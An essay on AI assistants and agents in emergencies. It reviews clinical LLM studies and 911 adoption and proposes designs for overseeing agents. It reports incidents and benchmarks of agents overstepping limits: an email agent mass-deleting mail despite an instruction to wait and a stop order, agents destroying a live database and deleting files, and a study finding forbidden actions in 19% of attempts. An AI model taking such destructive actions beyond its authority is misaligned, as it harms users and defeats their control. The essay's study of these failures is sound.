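A nurse who stays on the line can reasonably give a conditional answer, but a chatbot that gives one leaves the user to decide whether the condition applies, and the user may be too breathless or frightened to do that.

Language models continue to improve, but they still have the most trouble with dangerous cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison of GPT-5.5 and two other models, found that they answered many questions about breathing problems accurately and safely. However, all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases.

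None of these tests of newer models involved a real user. Three studies with real users, all medically trained, came to different conclusions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians improved their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed wrong answers to right ones almost five times as often as the reverse. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only about 65% of the time.

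The third study, *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, is the closest to an emergency. It describes a small trial in which teams of students handled simulated trauma cases. Access to a model made them neither faster nor more accurate. Teams with the model stopped to read its output, talked to each other less and often deferred to it. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, all of these teams chose a wrong answer.

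One explanation that fits all three is that a model helps most when someone has the whole case in front of them and time to type it in. In a trauma room, the facts arrive one at a time from several people, and the person typing stops listening. In Murphy's terms, the model reduced task demands but increased teamwork demands. The trauma trial was too small to settle this. Repeating Bean's experiment with current models would be more useful than testing them on another set of written cases.

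### Where emergency services use them

American emergency call centres are adopting AI quickly, mostly for routine work. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating it, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications staff. That figure includes both centres that rely on AI every night and centres that are still comparing suppliers. The staff thought centres should first use AI for transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

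Recent announcements follow the same order. *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes an agent called Ashley that will answer the non-emergency line in Boulder. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes a phased introduction at a regional dispatch centre, with support for several languages. According to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026), many centres are short-staffed and get a lot of non-emergency calls.

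These are plans and reasons rather than results. Starting with the non-emergency line is sensible because dispatchers get to know the system before they need it. But some people call that line about emergencies, so a city should ask how many of those calls the agent recognises and how many seconds it takes to pass them on.

Measured results are easier to find outside the call centre, though they often come from the company that made the tool:

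- Among disaster agencies, the best-measured case is still the damage-grading model from the 2024 hurricanes, which was not a language model.
- In ordinary clinics, Penda Health in Nairobi and OpenAI reported in 2025 on almost 40,000 visits. Clinicians with a language model in their record system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.
- For cyberattacks, Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its own security assistant with people new to the work. They handled simulated incidents about a quarter faster with it, and more accurately.
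- For software outages, Amazon announced an agent in December 2025 and estimated that it had found the root cause of more than 86% of the internal problems it had worked on.

The Penda result is the most instructive for novices. The model read the clinician's notes in the background and showed a coloured warning if something looked wrong, so nobody had to think to ask it a question or decide which facts to type. This design removes the first of the two breakdowns in Bean's experiment, but it works only where somebody is already writing the facts down.

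Amazon's figure is a success rate for diagnosis, which only requires an agent to read data. An agent that also restarts servers or restores data can make an outage worse, and the figure can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her instruction, which was to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger. The software had to compress the mail to fit the model's working memory. The instruction to wait was apparently lost in the process, and the agent began deleting messages.

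Yue sent a stop order from her phone, but the deletions continued. She wrote afterwards, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." She called it a "rookie mistake".

Few people know more than Yue about how such systems go wrong, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Yue had given the agent permission to delete mail and then asked it not to use that permission. Nothing enforced the request, and the email account still allowed the agent to delete mail. A novice is even less likely to see the difference between setting a permission and giving an instruction, because both feel like telling the machine what it may do.

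The test inbox was also a poor guide to how the system would handle the real one, just as repeated success in clear air is a poor guide to performance in smoke. The stop control was in another room.

Other reports from the same year describe similar accidents, mostly in less detail. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes an agent with unlimited permissions that mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that another deletion took nine seconds. The security company Cyera, in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, counts 188 cases of agents doing harm with no attacker involved. But Cyera sells protection against such harm, and nobody knows how many agent tasks went well over the same period.

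### How often agents exceed their instructions

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overreach. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases, including one much like Yue's. Each task had a permitted way to finish and a forbidden action that the agent was technically able to take. Four models, running in three kinds of agent software, made 6,864 attempts, and the agents did something forbidden in 19.2% of them.

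SmarterArticles presents this as roughly one delegated job in five, which reads too much into it. The researchers built the tasks around known failures and deliberately left the forbidden path open, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. The comparisons within the experiment are more useful:

| Condition | Attempts with a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
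| Ordinary pressures | 23.5% |
| Malicious instructions hidden in the task | 17.6% |
| Agent did not consult the user first | 21.6% |
| Agent consulted the user first | 14.0% |

Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference. The models overreached less when they consulted the user, but this is a correlation, and the tasks that prompted a question may have been easier to get right. The simulated user in the experiment answered at once and always refused anything forbidden, neither of which an exhausted shift manager would do reliably.

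Agents also check with users less often than their answers to test questions suggest. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged whether to go ahead with a proposed action or check with the user. In the other, it had to do the job itself with simulated tools. All ten models checked less often when doing the job, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A buyer who asks a supplier's agent what it would do in an emergency will therefore get too reassuring an answer, and should watch it work on a copy of the real system.

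### How an agent should behave with a novice

Suppose that ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays a ransom, is spreading through a small hospital at two in the morning. The IT specialist is an hour away. The night manager has an agent that can control the network, but has only used it to look up staff rotas. This example gives an idea of what good behaviour would require.

The agent should first ask for any fact that would change what it does. Here it needs to know whether any computer on the affected ward is connected to a patient, because disconnecting that computer could be worse than leaving it infected. It can skip a question if every answer leads to the same action. Pochampally separates asking for a fact from asking for permission. The manager also needs to be able to tell a question with a right answer, such as "Which ward?", from a request for a decision, such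 as "May I disconnect the pharmacy?"

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that members of the public valued an assistant's questions about their situation, even when these delayed the answer by several turns. But answering questions can also make people less likely to catch an assistant's mistakes. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday choices such as booking a dinner, and planted mistakes in some of its recommendations. The half who first answered two questions about their preferences accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other half, and spent less time reading them.

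The effect was strongest for mistakes on topics the assistant had asked about. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a mistake on one of these topics, and 43% accepted one on another topic. Being asked about a lock's installation seems to have convinced people that it was taken care of. An emergency agent still has to ask questions, so it should put the user's stated requirements next to the plan and show how the plan meets each one. Zheng and colleagues did not test this remedy, but it makes the mistake visible without requiring the user to remember the request.

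The agent should tell the manager what it cannot see before it proposes anything. If it reports, "I can see 14 computers on ward 3, but I cannot tell which are connected to medical equipment," the manager can send a nurse to look. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would be as little use here as with the victim detector.

The agent should then show a short preview of the plan that lists the actions in order, what each will affect, and which are irreversible. It should prefer steps that can be reversed. Disconnecting a computer stops the infection from spreading just as well as wiping it, and the specialist can reconnect it later. Models already hold back from irreversible actions to some extent. In Pochampally's matched scenarios, making an action irreversible reduced the share of runs in which a model went ahead by between 17 and 63 percentage points, depending on the model, which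 is too wide a range for a hospital to depend on.

Permissions should therefore sit outside the model, in the accounts and systems it connects to. Pochampally found that three of the models followed explicitly stated rules almost perfectly, so it is worth writing rules down. But Yue's rule was also explicit, and the agent lost it from memory. An agent whose account cannot delete backups will not delete them, even if it loses its instructions. The permissions should also expire when the emergency ends, because access that a user grants for one purpose tends to stay in place for others. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) calls this pattern overextension of delegated authority.

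Finally, when someone stops the agent, it should leave an account that the next person can use. The specialist who arrives at three needs something like this:

| | Account at 02:14 |
|---|---|
| Task | Stop the infection from spreading beyond ward 3 |
| Done | Disconnected 11 of 14 computers |
| Half done | Cancelled the pharmacy's shared password. The new one does not work yet, so nobody can log in. |
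| Not started | Checking the backups |
| To undo | Reconnect the computers from the attached list |
| Not known | Whether the other three computers are connected to patients |
| Waiting for a decision | Whether to close the laboratory's connection, which would delay blood results |

The half-done line matters most, because an agent that stops instantly may leave things worse than if it had finished the step. A good stop button therefore makes the agent finish or reverse the current step if that takes only a second or two, and report which it did. The program that runs the agent should compile the list from its log of completed actions, because the model's own account is less reliable, especially if a lost instruction caused the trouble.

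### Forty approvals

Having a person approve every action is a safeguard, but it can slow the response. If the hospital plan has 40 actions and each approval takes 15 seconds, approving them all takes 10 minutes, during which the ransomware keeps spreading. If only four are irreversible and the manager approves just those, approval takes one minute.

This saving assumes that the software knows which four they are. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a classifier that sorted software tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something. Used to enforce a ban on one category, it missed 14% of the tools that belonged there and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user changed these figures to 11% and 7%. Yan had chosen difficult tools on purpose, and the categories were not quite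 the same as "irreversible", but the figures are good enough for a rough calculation:

| What the manager approves | Expected approvals | Time | Irreversible actions that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40 | 10 min | 0 |
| The four irreversible actions, perfectly labelled | 4 | 1 min | 0 |
| Whatever the classifier flags | 4.9 | 73 s | 0.56 |
| The same, plus doubtful cases | 6.1 | 91 s | 0.44 |

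In the third row, the classifier flags on average 3.44 of the 4 irreversible actions in a plan (4 × 0.86) and 1.44 of the 36 harmless ones (36 × 0.04). If its errors are independent, at least one irreversible action goes through unchecked in about 45% of such plans (1 − 0.86⁴).

Most of those actions will be fine, because the agent is usually right. Suppose 5% of its irreversible actions are mistakes, and a person who sees one stops it 60% of the time. Compared with the third row, approving everything then prevents

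0.56 × 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 0.017

harmful actions per plan, or about one in 60 plans, and costs an extra 527 seconds each time. It is worth doing only if one such mistake does as much harm as 527 / 0.0168 ≈ 31,400 seconds of delay, which is almost nine hours. Wiping the only copy of the patients' drug records might well be that bad. Sending the wrong email to the cleaning contractor would not.

Adding the doubtful cases is a much better trade. It takes 18 seconds and prevents 0.12 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0036 harmful actions, so it is worthwhile if a mistake is worse than about 83 minutes of delay. A designer should start there, and then make mistakes less harmful. If the system copies every file before changing it, many irreversible actions become reversible and need no approval.

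The 60% comes from Yan's main experiment. People with no background in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, one saw only the actions that a model had picked out, and one set rules in advance for four kinds of action:

| | Requests during the day | Total time | Overreach blocked |
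|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 18 | 142 s | 60% |
| Model picks out the doubtful actions | 10 | 120 s | 54% |
| Rules in advance | 11 | 129 s | 40% |

People who had to approve every action took about eight seconds per action and still allowed two in five of the actions nobody had asked for. People who wrote rules in advance did worse, because they chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules and usually agreed when the agent asked. All three groups felt about equally in control.

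The number of requests was therefore not the main weakness. Each request described the action clearly, but people still approved many of them, perhaps because a phone call to the airport or cheap travel insurance sounds helpful. Also showing the original instruction, with a line such as "You did not ask for this", might lead people to reject more of them. In an emergency, the manager would have far more at stake than Yan's participants and much less attention for each request.

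### What carries over from robots

Several lessons about robots apply almost unchanged to AI agents. A novice should practise stopping the agent before giving it any work, using the device they will have with them. Someone should decide in advance what the agent does if the user's phone loses its signal, as a crew chooses a drone's lost-link behaviour before launch. The screen should show whether the agent is working on the live system or a copy, as it should show a robot's mode. The person at the keyboard should preferably know the job, as in the Idaho search experiment.

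Speed is the largest difference. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged accident in which an agent destroyed a developer's files at about 466 a second. At that rate, a user who takes ten seconds to react, as the Boeing pilots did, loses about 4,660 files before acting. Better alerts cannot help much, because thousands of files are gone before a person can respond. The agent needs an equivalent of hovering, either a limit on how many files it may delete in a minute or a waiting period before deletions take effect.

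Agents also have no bodies, so bystanders can't see one connecting to the wrong database the way they could see a robot heading for a staircase. Unless designers show bystanders what the agent is doing, such as with a live list of its actions on a wall screen, only the operator could notice a mistake.

Robots fail one at a time, but hundreds of call centres could buy the same language model. If it mishandles callers who whisper, it will do so at all of those centres at the same time, including a neighbouring centre that takes the overflow. The backup should therefore be a different system or, better, human call-takers.

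Language poses a subtler problem, because a chatbot can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, while the operator of a silent robot can judge it by what it does. Two of Bean's participants justified their choices by treating the chatbot as they would a person, one of them because it "seemed pretty confident." The evacuation robots influenced people with a single line of text, and an assistant can keep adding more.

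Software has a large advantage over robots because an agent can often run its plan on a copy of the data first, and a team can restore a database from a backup if the plan goes wrong. A robot's operator cannot rehearse on an exact copy of a damaged reactor, and a robot that falls down a staircase cannot be restored from a backup. The advantage depends on the copies existing and on the agent's account having no access to the backups.

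### Will better models make operators matter less?

There is a fairly strong argument that better models will probably make it unnecessary to train people to word their requests well. Most of the failures in Bean's experiment were failures of conversation, and a better model can ask for the missing symptom, give one clear instruction instead of three possibilities, and check that the user has understood. Agents now complete long technical tasks that no night manager could supervise step by step. By the earlier rule, a novice should hand over the work once the machine makes fewer mistakes than the novice would, and this becomes true of more jobs as models improve.

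The experiments on agents weaken the argument a little. Longer reasoning did not reduce overreach in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so intelligence alone does not seem to keep an agent within its instructions. But the rate of overreach varied from 10.5% to 26.6% between set-ups, which suggests that developers can reduce it.

A model could have much of the local knowledge that, along with authority, is usually said to remain with people. Much of what the Fukushima operators knew from memory could have been in a database, and a model connected to the hospital's equipment register would not need a nurse to find out what is plugged in where. Some facts will always be missing, such as a door that someone propped open an hour ago, and damage to a site destroys the sensors that would have detected them. People will have to supply those facts, so the model still has to be good at prompting people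 for them.

A model's authority to make a decision does not depend on its ability. Closing the laboratory's connection protects the network but delays blood results for waiting patients, and someone has to be accountable for that choice. Even if the best available model could predict both effects more accurately than the night manager, it would have no right to choose between them. A hospital could delegate the decision to the model in advance, as it lets a defibrillator determine whether to shock a patient, but its managers would then have made the choice earlier and in better conditions.

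A more capable agent therefore changes what the night manager needs to learn. An hour of training on how to phrase requests would be largely wasted, and would be better spent teaching the manager which decisions are theirs to make, whom to wake for the others, and where the stop button is.
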